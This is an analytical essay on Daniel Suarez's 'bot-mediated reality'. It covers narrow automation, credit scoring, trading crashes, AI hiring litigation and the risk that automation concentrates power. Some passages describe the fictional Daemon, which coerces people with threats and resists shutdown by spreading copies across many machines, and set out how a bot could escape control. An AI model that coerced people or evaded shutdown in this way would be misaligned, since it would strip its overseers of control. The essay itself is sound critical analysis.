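# Daniel Suarez on "bot-mediated reality" and the danger of narrow automation

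## What Suarez means by a bot and by bot-mediated reality

The American novelist Daniel Suarez used the phrase "bot-mediated reality" in 2008 to describe a world in which automated programs stand between people and the services, information and decisions they depend on. For example, a lender's software scores a loan applicant, a toll camera bills a driver, and a ranking program picks what a reader sees. None of these programs is conscious or has general intelligence. Suarez argued that they need neither to take control away from people, and that this made them a more immediate danger than the thinking machines in films.

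Suarez came to the subject from business software. Born in New Jersey in 1964, he studied English literature, moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s and first wrote code for a company while managing commercial property, as he told Carsten Kuhr in *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (2015). He then spent nearly two decades designing systems for large companies in industries including defence, finance and entertainment. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he traced his unease to that work, during which he would catch himself thinking that the algorithm on his desk "tells a thousand people what to do". John Johnston's *Webbots and Machinic Agency* (2012) relates that Suarez once sold a program online for changing the weather in computer games, using an automatic payment system, and noticed several years later that the payments had been accumulating in his bank account. This led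 him to wonder what else a program could do for its owner after the owner's death.

That became *Daemon*, a thriller in which a dead game designer's software recruits and directs living people. Literary agents found it too technical, so Suarez published it himself in 2006 as Leinad Zeraus, his own name backwards. He told Time that he did not want clients to know he was writing about hacking while he was working inside their networks, but in Publishers Weekly's *The Power of the Web* (2008) he said he chose the pseudonym mainly because a made-up name would dominate its own Google results. Dutton reissued the book under his real name in January 2009, and it became a bestseller.

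### The talk and its record

Suarez gave the talk "Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality" on 8 August 2008 in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes very long-term thinking. Rhizome's event announcement, *Daemon* (2008), lists Stewart Brand as the host and the length as about an hour and a half. A recording survives, and the foundation's page for the talk, *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality* (2008), has a written summary of a few hundred words.

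The summary is much the easier of the two to quote, but its sentences are not Suarez's, and it is not certain who wrote them. A Long Now post of 19 August 2008, *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon: Bot-Mediated Reality"*, prints the opening lines under the name of the forecaster Paul Saffo, then directs readers to "the rest of Peter Schwartz's Summary", naming another forecaster. Whoever wrote it misspelt the speaker's pseudonym as "Zaurus" and headed the text "Bot-dominated Reality". That is a stronger claim than the talk's title, because it implies that bots are already in control rather than acting as intermediaries.

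Two other accounts help to check the summary. Jonathan Stray wrote up the talk the next day in *Weak AI Will Win*, and Johnston, a scholar at Emory University, cites the recording. The summariser and Johnston both say Suarez described a "Darwinian struggle" with narrow AI, so the phrase is probably his, unless Johnston took it from the summary. The interviews are a safer source for his exact words.

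### The terms

Suarez used the word "bot" "generically and broadly", as Stray put it, to mean any program that acts on its own once someone has started it. Network engineers in 2008 usually used it much more narrowly, for either a web crawler, which copies a page and follows its links to more pages, or a piece of malicious software on a hijacked computer, part of a "botnet" that sends spam or floods a website on command. His meaning is close to "daemon", the programmer's term behind the novel's title, which Penguin Random House (2009) describes as a program that runs silently in the background until a set event or time.

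Suarez himself uses "bot" this broadly. Frank Rieger interviewed him for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and in the English text on the P2P Foundation's page *Daemon*, Suarez classes both stock-trading programs and credit-scoring algorithms as bots that make "life-changing decisions" about large parts of the population.

The summariser calls such programs "at best narrow AI". Narrow AI is software that performs a limited task by rules or learned patterns and has no general ability. "At best" means that some of these programs may be too simple to count as narrow AI.

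Three further terms are easily confused. Strong AI is a machine with general, human-like intelligence. The summariser's example is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Because HAL pleads for its life, people tend to picture strong AI as conscious, though general ability does not by definition require consciousness. Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling pain. A mouse very probably has it, despite lacking human-like intelligence. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, whether or not it feels anything. Stray blurs these ideas when he reports the talk, moving in one sentence from "hyper-intelligence" to the appearance of consciousness on the internet. The distinction matters because we can't infer how capable a program is, or might become, from its lack of an inner life.

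### The everyday examples

The summary opens with the example of a mortgage: "A bot determined your FICA score and thus whether you got the loan." The writer meant FICO, the credit score; FICA is the American payroll tax. A program calculates the score from a person's record of payments, debts, the age of their accounts and their recent applications for credit. The lender then decides whether to make the loan by setting a threshold for the score, considering other facts such as income, and applying its own rules, often through more software. Stray was therefore more exact when he wrote that online loan software "embodies the policies of the lender".

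An American applicant can dispute errors in the file, and a lender that turns someone down has to give its main reasons. But the applicant cannot dispute the formula, which the company keeps secret. This gives real force to Suarez's complaint to Rieger that these are "blackbox" systems whose errors very often hurt people rather than the bots.

Directory enquiries (411 in the United States) is a much weaker case. The program receives a spoken name and a town, picks the best-matching listing and connects the call. A mistake usually has minor consequences, and a caller who gets the wrong number knows it within seconds and can try again or ask for an operator.

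Toll roads fall somewhere between the two. A camera photographs the plate, software reads the characters, and a database matches them to an account or a registered owner, who gets the bill. The summariser adds that these systems "report you if you have an outstanding violation", so a misread letter could send a stranger a fine. The stranger can contest it, though, using the same photograph as evidence.

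With street cameras, it becomes hard to say what the program decides, if anything. Stray cites an estimate of 500,000 surveillance cameras on private property in London in 2002, and adds that no human watches the screens. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that a program is analyzing the footage. A camera system that only records decides nothing. If software compares each face with a list and alerts a guard, it has made a selection, and the passer-by has no way of learning that it happened.

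Phone tracking is similar. The network has to know roughly where a phone is to deliver calls to it, and a sensor in a shop can pick up the identifier that a Bluetooth device broadcasts. Both produce a log. The decision comes later, when an advertiser or a police force elsewhere uses the log, and by then the person has nobody obvious to complain to. In 2008 the summariser described this as a gauntlet of sensors that people walk through without knowing it. By 2015 Suarez put more weight on consent. He told Kuhr that most people had agreed to carry a tracking device around the clock because they wanted what the smartphone offered. In the same interview he extended his worry to social media, where users get no meaningful say in what an algorithm shows them. That example fits the word "mediated" better than anything in the 2008 summary, because the program controls the user's picture of events.

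### Does the word pick out one kind of thing?

A thermostat passes Suarez's test. Once someone sets it, it reads the temperature and switches the boiler on and off for years without further instruction. Older thermostats do the same with a bending strip of metal instead of a program. But acting without supervision is not enough to make a thing worrying. Nobody fears a thermostat, because its effects stay in the house and anyone who is cold can turn the dial.

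Whether a program is a bot in the sense that troubles Suarez depends on how its output is connected to an action. A spreadsheet formula seems not to qualify, because it recalculates when someone changes a cell and nothing more happens until someone reads the result. A credit score is produced in much the same way, by doing arithmetic on a file on request. If a loan officer looks at the score and then thinks about the applicant, the formula is a tool. It becomes a gatekeeper if the bank's system sends out a refusal whenever the score falls below a threshold. Two banks could therefore run identical scoring code and only one would have a bot, because someone at that bank chose to connect the score to the refusal.

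A clerk ordered to refuse everyone below the threshold would send the applicant the same letter as the program. Much of what Suarez dislikes about bots is what people have always disliked about bureaucracy, and a critic could fairly say that the software is beside the point. But Suarez argues, as Johnston reports, that bots are cheap to make and run and have few needs compared with the humans they replace, so an organisation can apply a rule to millions of cases that it could never have afforded to staff. A clerk can also notice that the file belongs to another man of the same name, pick up the phone, or resign and talk to a newspaper. A program does none of this unless somebody built it in. This is the best reason for treating automated rules as a separate subject, and it suggests defining a bot more narrowly than Suarez does, as a program whose output takes effect on a person without anyone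 looking at the case.

That definition covers the automatic loan refusal and the toll bill but excludes the thermostat, the unwatched camera and probably 411. Suarez uses the word more broadly, to include all of these as well as spam senders and hijacked computers, and this weakens his argument. As Johnston reports the lecture, the evidence for the rise of the bots was growth in the number of bots, the amount of malware and the size of hard disks. Growth in malware is evidence about internet crime, but it doesn't show that lenders have stopped reviewing refusals. Similarly, the summariser's comparison of bots to parasites fits a program that takes over a computer against the owner's wishes, but not a plate reader that a highway authority bought, maintains and can switch off.

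Stray gives a reason to keep the broad sense of "bot" anyway. On his reading, the danger lies in the whole collection of programs, because there are already too many for any one person to understand "all their possible interactions", and a list of only the individually harmful ones would miss that. This is a good point about programs that act on each other's output, as when one trading program sells because another has sold. It applies less to programs like a toll reader and a spam sender, which may share a network for years without affecting one another.

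### The forecast for 2010

The summary's one dated prediction is that, at the growth rates of the time, bots would be the "majority users of the Net" by 2010. Stray, who also reported the talk, has Suarez predicting that machine-to-machine traffic, such as stock-control systems placing orders, would overtake all human traffic "in the next few years". If Stray heard correctly, the summariser may have turned a forecast about traffic into one about users. A forecast about users is almost impossible to check, because nobody can count all the programs. One crawler can open thousands of connections, and Johnston mentions single attacks that used fifty or sixty thousand hijacked machines under one person's command.

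Traffic can at least be counted, although the result depends on the unit. People account for far more of the data than programs do, since one streamed film uses more data than many thousands of a crawler's page requests. Programs account for a much larger share of requests to websites than of data, because a crawler can request thousands of pages in the time a person takes to read one. Most published counts of requests come from security companies. Such a company sees only its own customers' traffic, has to guess which visitors are programs, and has a reason to publicise the problem because it sells protection against them.

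The forecast could therefore be wrong about a year's traffic measured by volume of data and right about the same traffic measured by number of requests, and the summariser did not say which was meant. Neither measure counts bots as Suarez defines them. A bank can calculate a credit score inside its own data centre without adding to internet traffic, and a search engine's crawler can make millions of requests without affecting anyone's life.

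## How a program that understands nothing can direct people

Suarez's argument depends on what a single bot can get a person to do. He held that a program can direct people without understanding anything. It needs rules for what should happen next, something that people want or fear, and a way to check whether they have complied. His fullest example is the Daemon, the program at the centre of his first novel and its 2010 sequel, *Freedom (TM)*. He explained its design in the interview with Frank Rieger.

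### The Daemon's design

In the first novel, the game designer Matthew Sobol leaves behind a program, the Daemon, that scans online news for a report of his death. That report activates the Daemon, and later news stories trigger other parts of it. The review site Mal Warwick on Books quotes the novel's description of the program as "a collection of specific rules searching for recognizable patterns". Suarez told Rieger that it was at heart a "logic tree", meaning a branching set of if-then rules. At each branch the program tests a condition, and the result determines which instruction it carries out next. Copies of its parts run on many computers, so nobody can stop it by unplugging one.

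The early version was designed to infect corporate networks, attract human followers, and manage those followers so that they completed tasks. It used consumer data and social networks to find recruits, and Sobol's online games picked out players with useful skills and certain personality traits.

Each task then follows the same cycle. The Daemon sends someone an instruction, with a reward for obeying or a threat for refusing. It searches several public news feeds for a report that the event has happened, and follows a different branch of its program depending on whether it finds one. In one scene, company officers watch a video in which Sobol tells them that his program now controls their computer systems and will wipe the company's data if it detects any contact with the authorities. Sobol recorded the speech before he died. The program only has to play it and watch for a call to the police,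 because the officers themselves understand the threat.

News is a poor check, though, because software can match a name and a word such as "killed" but cannot tell whether the report is true. The police could fool the Daemon by planting a false story. Suarez's answer was that the Daemon's followers act as its "eyes and ears". They have reason to report honestly because they have a stake in its survival and reputations to protect. On the darknet, the private network that the Daemon's recruits build, anyone with the right glasses can see a member's rating. Members also have a rank, on a scale of two hundred levels, that determines what they can do.

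The rewards and penalties are blunt. *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), an article on the two novels in the journal *Humanities*, describes how a member called Moley receives 2,000 network credits for killing someone who broke the rules. Another character loses access to every service for hoarding communal goods.

As members gained power, they began to set tasks of their own, which added new branches to the tree. By the time millions of people had joined, Suarez said, the Daemon was no longer the system Sobol had designed. It measured success by its members' upvotes and downvotes.

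By then people were doing most of the thinking. Giguère (2013), in *A New Hegemonic Hope*, quotes a member called Loki, who tells a government codebreaker that nobody obeys the Daemon like an automaton and that the darknet is "just a reflection of the people in it". Giguère finds "no subjective presence" in the Daemon and likens it to the Stoics' *hegemonikon*, or directing principle. He asks how such a thing could motivate anyone, and suggests that it might guide people, seduce them into giving up their own judgment, or offer a plan so rational that they go along with it. Suarez gave Rieger a much simpler explanation, which is that the Daemon pays and threatens people, and they work out for themselves how to earn the pay.

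*From Parasite to Symbiont* borrows a related idea from N. Katherine Hayles, a literary theorist who published an article on Suarez in 2015. Hayles argued that thinking cannot be separated from a particular body in a particular place, so the paper describes the Daemon's operatives as its "embodied interfaces". It is more critical than Loki of the terms of membership, under which there are "no votes, no appeals". This is compatible with what Suarez said about upvotes, because members can rate each other's work without having any say in the consequences of a low rating.

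### Rieger's objection

Rieger found the Daemon "implausibly accurate". He said Sobol would have needed supernatural powers to write and test all that software and to model how events might unfold. Rieger asked whether Suarez expected a breakthrough in programming, or software that could improve itself.

Suarez thought an incremental advance would be enough. He agreed that no single person could build the Daemon, but said the same was true of most software. Sobol was the chief technology officer of a successful games company, and many of its developers worked on parts of the program without knowing what those parts were for. Suarez said self-improvement already existed in the form of crowdsourcing. Under the reputation system, members who improve the Daemon grow rich and those who try to wreck it die, so the program gets better even though it cannot improve itself.

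This is a good explanation of who does the work once the Daemon has a crowd to correct it. But before then, the Daemon has to recruit its first members, take over companies and frame a detective for its own crimes. Rieger found those feats hard to believe.

Suarez conceded that a real Daemon would make all sorts of mistakes. But because it had no central core, he said, a failure might be fatal for one thread or one human user without bringing down the whole system. He had written scenes in which it failed, including some that left followers "marooned in a hopeless logic loop". He thought these scenes were accurate but cut them because they slowed the story. Since the published novel leaves out these failures, it isn't evidence that such a system would work.

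Having no core also lets another copy take over when a machine breaks, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the plan, because every copy has any bad rule Sobol wrote. Errors build up when each step depends on the one before. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed is about 36%. Sobol's plan has far more than twenty steps, and many of them depend on frightened or greedy strangers.

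Other readers were more generous. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010) praised *Daemon* as a novel about computers that "gets it right", unlike the many that give machines human powers or impossible influence over the physical world. Barberi (2012), in *Vom Dämonischen*, stressed that Suarez's fiction draws on studies of real technologies, especially military ones. Both may be right about the individual technologies, but Rieger doubted whether they would all work together, in the right order, with nobody in charge.

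### Credit scores

Real systems can be much less ambitious and still change what people do. Suarez told Rieger that credit-scoring systems "alter human behavior", because people strive to raise or keep their scores much as players try to reach the next level of a game. American borrowers do behave like this. Some keep a credit card they never use, because closing it can lower their score. Others take out a small loan they don't need so they can build a record of repayment. Borrowers know roughly which habits count but not the secret formula, so they swap tips, as gamers do.

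Like the Daemon, the credit score has a rule, a reward and a check, since lenders report payments and later scores reflect them. The main difference is that it sets no tasks. Its designers built it to predict who will repay, and its influence on people's behavior is a side effect.

A score can direct borrowers because it rises when they do what the formula rewards, so they can learn from the result and keep adjusting. This feedback makes Suarez's comparison with a game fair. The weather also changes people's plans, but it doesn't respond to what they do.

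The score also avoids Rieger's objection. No long plan depends on any one result, and a lender can make money from a score that is wrong about many people so long as it is right often enough. This fits Suarez's remark that such systems last "as long as they are profitable". A program can direct people without being accurate about each of them, and the people it gets wrong bear much of the harm.

### The flash crash

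Suarez's other example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. The best-known case of automated trading going wrong is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Henkel (2014), in *Stock Trades in Milliseconds*, writes that the Dow Jones share index fell by about 1,000 points, or 9%, and recovered within minutes.

American regulators traced the crash to an already unsettled market and one large investor's automated order to sell stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The selling program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume. The selling program responded by selling faster as the market fell.

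The program had a rule and a check, but the check relied on trading volume, which was misleading that afternoon. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of willing buyers, but much of this trading came from programs reselling what they had just bought. A human trader watching the price would probably have stopped. The Daemon has the same weakness when it relies on the news, because both programs act on a sign of success and cannot detect when that sign is false.

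The crash, though, is weaker evidence than the credit score that programs direct people. It mostly shows programs triggering each other, which supports Stray's point about interactions that no one person can follow. Many of the people involved were trying to get out of the market, and no program had offered them a reward or threatened them.

### Screening job applicants

Suarez's closest remark about employment came in his interview with Time, where he said that the more efficient a system is, the fewer people it needs to run it. He thought this "goes counter to democracy". His worry was about people losing work to software. Software that helps choose who gets work is an extension of his argument, though he didn't give it as an example.

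The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used it. According to UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*, the rejections often came within minutes or overnight, and he argues that this speed suggests that software, not a recruiter, rejected him. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

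Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three disputed features, which help decide which applications a recruiter sees. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch brings up past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider. Each customer turns on and configures the features.

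If these tools direct anyone, they direct both applicants and recruiters. Applicants reword their résumés to match the posting, much as borrowers manage their credit scores. A recruiter with a thousand applications and only an afternoon to read them may open just the top fifty on the list, and so never consider the other 950 people, even while making every decision personally.

It is much harder to show that this happened to Mobley. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join his age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports Workday's statement that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. That figure is not a count of decisions by AI, because it also includes rejections by people who read the applications.

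On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. It argued that for the great majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. It added that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Bot Mutiny also reports that Workday said the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

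The comparison between employers makes it hard to infer an AI from a rejection letter. It proves less about the software, because unsuccessful applicants see only rejection or silence, and these would look the same even if a tool made them more frequent for older people. A reply that arrives in five minutes almost certainly came from a program, but it may have been a simple filter that the employer had set, such as one that rejects anyone without a driving licence. The best evidence may be Workday's own tests for bias, but Law360 reported in June 2026 that a judge had ruled them protected by attorney-client privilege, so the plaintiffs will not get them.

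### Who made the decision?

The main objection to Suarez's premise is that people chose the goals these programs pursue. A lender wanted fewer bad loans, an investor wanted to sell, and an employer wanted fewer applications to read. Someone at the investor's firm, or at its broker, decided to leave price out of the selling rule. Saying that "the bot decided" hides that person's role, which may benefit them.

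Workday relies on a version of this objection. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", on the grounds that the employers rejected the candidates. The court has not yet accepted that this clears the company. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court declined to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly handed over to it some of the rejecting and advancing of candidates. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool.

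The objection is right about responsibility, since Sobol chose the Daemon's first goals, and Suarez can accept it without giving up his premise. His premise is about how a program gets people to act, and a program that follows somebody's orders can still do that without understanding anything.

Outcomes also reflect human choices in different ways. A bank that sets a cut-off score has decided every case below it in advance. But suppose an employer asks for applicants who resemble its best past hires, most of whom were young when hired. A program that learns from those records may mark down older people although nobody wrote a rule about age. This is essentially what the plaintiffs allege about Workday's tools, as Mills describes the claim. If the plaintiffs are right, the employers decided to use a rule without finding out what it did. They are still responsible for the result, but they did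 not decide to reject older applicants.

The objection does rule out the idea that such a program has power of its own. A credit score influences people because lenders base loans on it, and a ranking of applicants matters because an employer has jobs to give. The Daemon is different because Sobol left it tens of millions of dollars and a way to recruit killers, so it can keep paying and threatening people after everyone who chose its goals is dead.

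## How automation could concentrate power and escape control

Outside fiction, a program's power comes from whoever owns it or acts on its output, so the number of such people matters. The 2008 summary of Suarez's talk warns that a few people could control the bots everyone else depends on, or that the last person able to control a bot could die while the bot keeps running. Fixing either problem can make the other worse, so it helps to consider them separately.

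### The route to despotism

The summariser calls bots "vectors for despotism" and gives the reasoning in a couple of sentences. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Bots spread because they are useful.
2. Institutions come to depend on them.
3. Only a few people understand or control them.
4. So a few people can run society, while everyone else decides nothing of consequence.

Bots clearly spread because they are useful. Stray noted that nobody has to plan this spread. Google earns millions of dollars from each tiny improvement in interpreting people's clicking habits, so it keeps improving, and a programmer at a bank has the same motive on a smaller scale.

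The summariser adds that "parasites don't need to be smart to be dangerous". The malaria parasite is a single cell with no brain, and it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year because it can reproduce inside them. The comparison is fair in that the harm a thing does depends on what it can get into, and intelligence is only one way of getting in. But parasites evolve without anyone's help, and the summariser admits that bots do not do so "yet". A bot can also be harder to get rid of than a parasite if somebody wants it. Malaria patients want to be cured, but a bank that gave up its scoring software would lose business to the banks that kept theirs.

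Once an institution has let go of the people who used to do the work by hand, it depends on the program that replaced them and cannot switch it off without stopping the work. Suarez described the result to Time as a civilisation built like a "precision machine", very efficient until something unexpected happens. He complained that even his trash cans came from 8,000 miles away.

### The high-tech priests

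In an interview with Frank Rieger, Suarez said that profitable systems such as credit scoring eventually become institutions in their own right, with "a caste of high-tech priests" who are the only ones to know their "dark mysteries".

In most companies, the people who maintain a system don't have the power suggested by the image of priests whom believers need to reach a god. Understanding a system and controlling it usually fall to different people, though the argument depends on their going together. The programmer who maintains a lender's software can read the rule for refusing loans but has no authority to change it, while a director who could change it within days may never have seen the code. Still, both groups are small, and neither includes the people applying for loans.

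In the novels, people who understand the program also have some control over it. Members of the Daemon's network who rise high enough can set tasks for others, and Suarez told Rieger that the program eventually evolved through "its own priestly caste". Anyone who joins the network can try to enter this caste, but banks don't offer their customers a similar opportunity.

Suarez objects to power that nobody can hold to account. He runs a company himself and told Time that he was not against corporations, only against "unanswerable concentrations of power" in government, business or religion. As an example, he told Kuhr in 2015 that private contractors carried out 70% of the functions of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, and that few people could name any of them.

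### Does despotism follow?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. Everyone depends on the electricity grid, and only a few engineers and managers understand or control it, yet they do not rule the country. Regulators set electricity prices, courts hear claims against the people who run the grid, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint the regulators. To show that dependence would lead to despotism, Suarez also has to show that ordinary people would lose the means to hold the few people in control accountable.

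Suarez gave a reason in a June 2013 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*. He said feudal power stayed at the very top because castles and armoured knights were so expensive. Gunpowder made the size of an army matter more, and rulers who needed large armies began to share power with the people who served in them. He called for an international ban on weapons that choose their own targets, because an army of them would need so few people that it could reverse that shift.

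The same reasoning can apply to work. A government that relies on millions of clerks, drivers and nurses has to keep them fairly content, because they can strike. If software does the work, the government has less reason to listen to them. Some AI researchers now call a similar process "gradual disempowerment". But people can also have political power without being needed. Pensioners have a great deal of influence in most democracies, although no employer or army needs them, because they vote and governments count the votes. Suarez could reply that rulers accepted elections when they needed mass armies and may not go on accepting them. That is possible, but it is a prediction about how long institutions last, and we can't settle it by studying software. Suarez told Kuhr that if things continued as they were, the public might have no real power "in thirty or forty years", which means 2045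 to 2055, though he added that it might not take so long.

Suarez mostly describes an accident. He told Time that if the two novels had a theme, it was unintended consequences. The historian Jill Lepore sees more intention. Hedges (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, presents her book as a study of a small Silicon Valley elite that wants automated systems to replace liberal democracy. This difference matters because a novelist's warning may stop people from causing an accident, but it won't deter people who want the result.

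The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Godfather of Security, Bruce Schneier, Rewires Democracy* that government by AI would be a dystopia even if every decision were perfect, because democracy is the process of deciding and people would have lost it. On that view, rule by a few people with good software would be harmful even if they governed well, and better bots could not repair the loss.

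### Who decided before the bots?

An anonymous viewer of the 2008 recording commented on Soob's *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2008) that Suarez credited people before bots with "an inordinate amount of decision-making prowess". The viewer had been reading Montaigne and found the idea of a lost golden age funny. Much of this criticism is fair, because most people did not decide very much before bots either. In 1950, an American who wanted a mortgage had to satisfy a bank manager who owed no explanation and could legally refuse an applicant for being Black or an unmarried woman.

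Systems too large for anyone in them to understand are not new either. The political scientist Henry Farrell groups AI with markets and bureaucracies. Sahay (2026) explains in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* that each works from a simplified picture of society, like a compressed photograph that has lost detail. Each also depends on many people's decisions and involves more than any of them knows. A single baker doesn't set the price of flour, for example, and an official at a large ministry couldn't describe everything it does.

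Suarez's argument requires only that ordinary people have less say with bots than they would have had without them, whether or not there was ever a golden age. The best evidence for this would be a fall in the number of people whose cooperation a ruler or company needs, because a ministry run by ten thousand clerks has ten thousand people who might refuse an order or leak it. Suarez would have to show that this number is falling across society, and counts of bots and malware do not show that.

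Automation can also spread power, and Suarez's own career is a good example. He told Kuhr that when he self-published *Daemon*, he found a cheap way to reach programmers and game developers directly, and that agents and publishers then came to him. Twenty years earlier, a novelist in his position would probably have needed a publisher to get the book to many strangers.

In Plutopia News Network's *Bruce Schneier*, Schneier describes AI as a tool that amplifies power, so it can help citizens take part in government or help an authoritarian state watch them. The outcome then depends on who already has power. In *Rewiring Democracy*, he told Jacobsen that big technology companies had already shown how the powerful gain more power and use it to obtain laws that protect them. This explains how a few people might end up in charge better than the summariser's account does, because it includes the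 step from owning the software to escaping the rules. It also makes the outcome depend on politics, so despotism is a risk of automation but not its natural result.

### The orphaned program

The second danger, which requires no despot, is an orphaned program, one that keeps running after the people able to control or understand it are gone. In the summariser's worst case, the only person who knows the password to a company's bot dies, and the bot becomes autonomous. Suarez's forgotten payment system for his weather software came close to being orphaned, though he was alive and could have shut it down at any time.

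A lost password stops people from changing a program, but they can usually still unplug the computer, so it is a weak example of a bot escaping control. To escape control, a bot has to run on many machines that no single owner can reach, or do a job that its owner is unwilling to interrupt. The Daemon has both protections, since its copies are spread across the world and it threatens to destroy the data of any company that resists. An ordinary payroll program has only the second. If the one person who understood it died, the company would probably leave it running, because shutting it down would mean paying nobody that month.

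### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of forgotten code doing serious damage happened at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

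Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when it had traded all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

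In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

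At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept trading after it had filled each order.

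Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the router, and its monitoring screen did not display it. In one attempt at a repair, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code was still on those servers, so Power Peg started up there too.

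Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million. The trades also affected other investors, since in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Knight had forgotten about Power Peg, but the company still owned all eight servers and employed people who could log in to them. They stopped the program within the hour. The case therefore gives little support to the idea of a bot that nobody can switch off.

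The Knight case is much better evidence about understanding. Knight's technicians had full control of the router, but they made the problem worse because they did not know what the old code would do. The summariser feared a world in which "only a small group of people understand how society works". If anyone at Knight belonged to that group, Suarez's priestly caste, the technicians did, and they did not understand the system either. Compliance staff had been trying since 2011 to write a complete description of the firm's trading systems and controls, and added one important trading desk only in July 2012.

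The rescue was also quick partly because the firm running the software was the one losing money. A firm that loses hundreds of millions of dollars in a morning has a strong reason to find the fault and stop it. A lender whose software wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty may never notice, since those applicants take their business elsewhere. Forgotten code of that kind could run for years without causing anything that looks like an emergency.

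A blog post on the novel, *Daemon's bot-mediated reality* (2009), argues optimistically that power and its counterbalances "evolve in lockstep". Knight's case suggests that the counterbalances do evolve, but with a delay. The SEC adopted a rule in 2010 that required brokers to control this kind of risk. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate under the rule in March 2012, believing that the firm complied. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule only after the collapse, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the error had already cost it.

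### A network for humans only

The first remedy in the 2008 summary of Suarez's talk is a new internet "hard-coded with democratic values". Its core would be a darknet, by which Suarez means an encrypted network separate from the public internet, and only people who could prove they were human could join. In Stray's slightly different account, some bots could also operate there if their code was vetted and open for anyone to read.

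Open code would directly address the secrecy of these programs. If a lender had to publish its scoring rule, a rejected applicant could find someone to check it. Stray liked the idea but doubted it would work, because people can vet each program and still fail to predict how the programs will behave together. He also thought people would hand control to software on the new network because it was convenient, as they had on the old one. This second objection is serious because the plan changes who may enter the network but not the incentive to automate.

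Someone would also have to decide who is human. A government office could check passports, but the government could then shut out its critics by refusing to verify them. A company could scan faces or eyes, but it would then have a register of everyone on the network. Members could vouch for one another without a central office, but a member could take money to vouch for a spammer. With any of these methods, a verified person could log in and let a program do the typing. To prevent that, the network would need to keep checking people after they logged in, which is the surveillance Suarez wanted to escape.

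A central register would be a tempting source of power. Farrell and Abe Newman have written about how states turn central networks into weapons. Sahay's example is the American use of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. A bank cut off from SWIFT can barely trade abroad. If jobs, news and friends were all on the human-only network, exclusion would be at least as bad for a person. The novels do not solve this problem, because a bot called the Daemon decides who can join the darknet. One character describes the darknet as "populated only by humans the Daemon has recruited".

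Suarez seems to have been aware of the risk. When Time compared his darknet to nineteenth-century utopian communities, he replied that a utopia can quickly become a dystopia, and that he did not want to say this was exactly what people should do.

### Labels and tame bots

The summariser also proposes augmented reality tools, such as glasses that lay information over what the wearer sees, to reveal bots in the physical world. Suarez had a more practical version by 2013. In the talk that Amara transcribed, he wanted every robot and drone to leave the factory with a digitally signed identity that others could check and forgers could not easily copy. Any citizen could then use an app to see which machines were nearby and where they had been. Illegal drones would not identify themselves, so towns would use their own sensors and drones to find them and alert people.

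This plan is sensible for machines that move around in public, but it does much less about the bots in his early examples. A passer-by could learn from a label who owns a street camera without learning whether its software is comparing faces with a list. A credit-scoring program does not operate in a public place where people could see a label.

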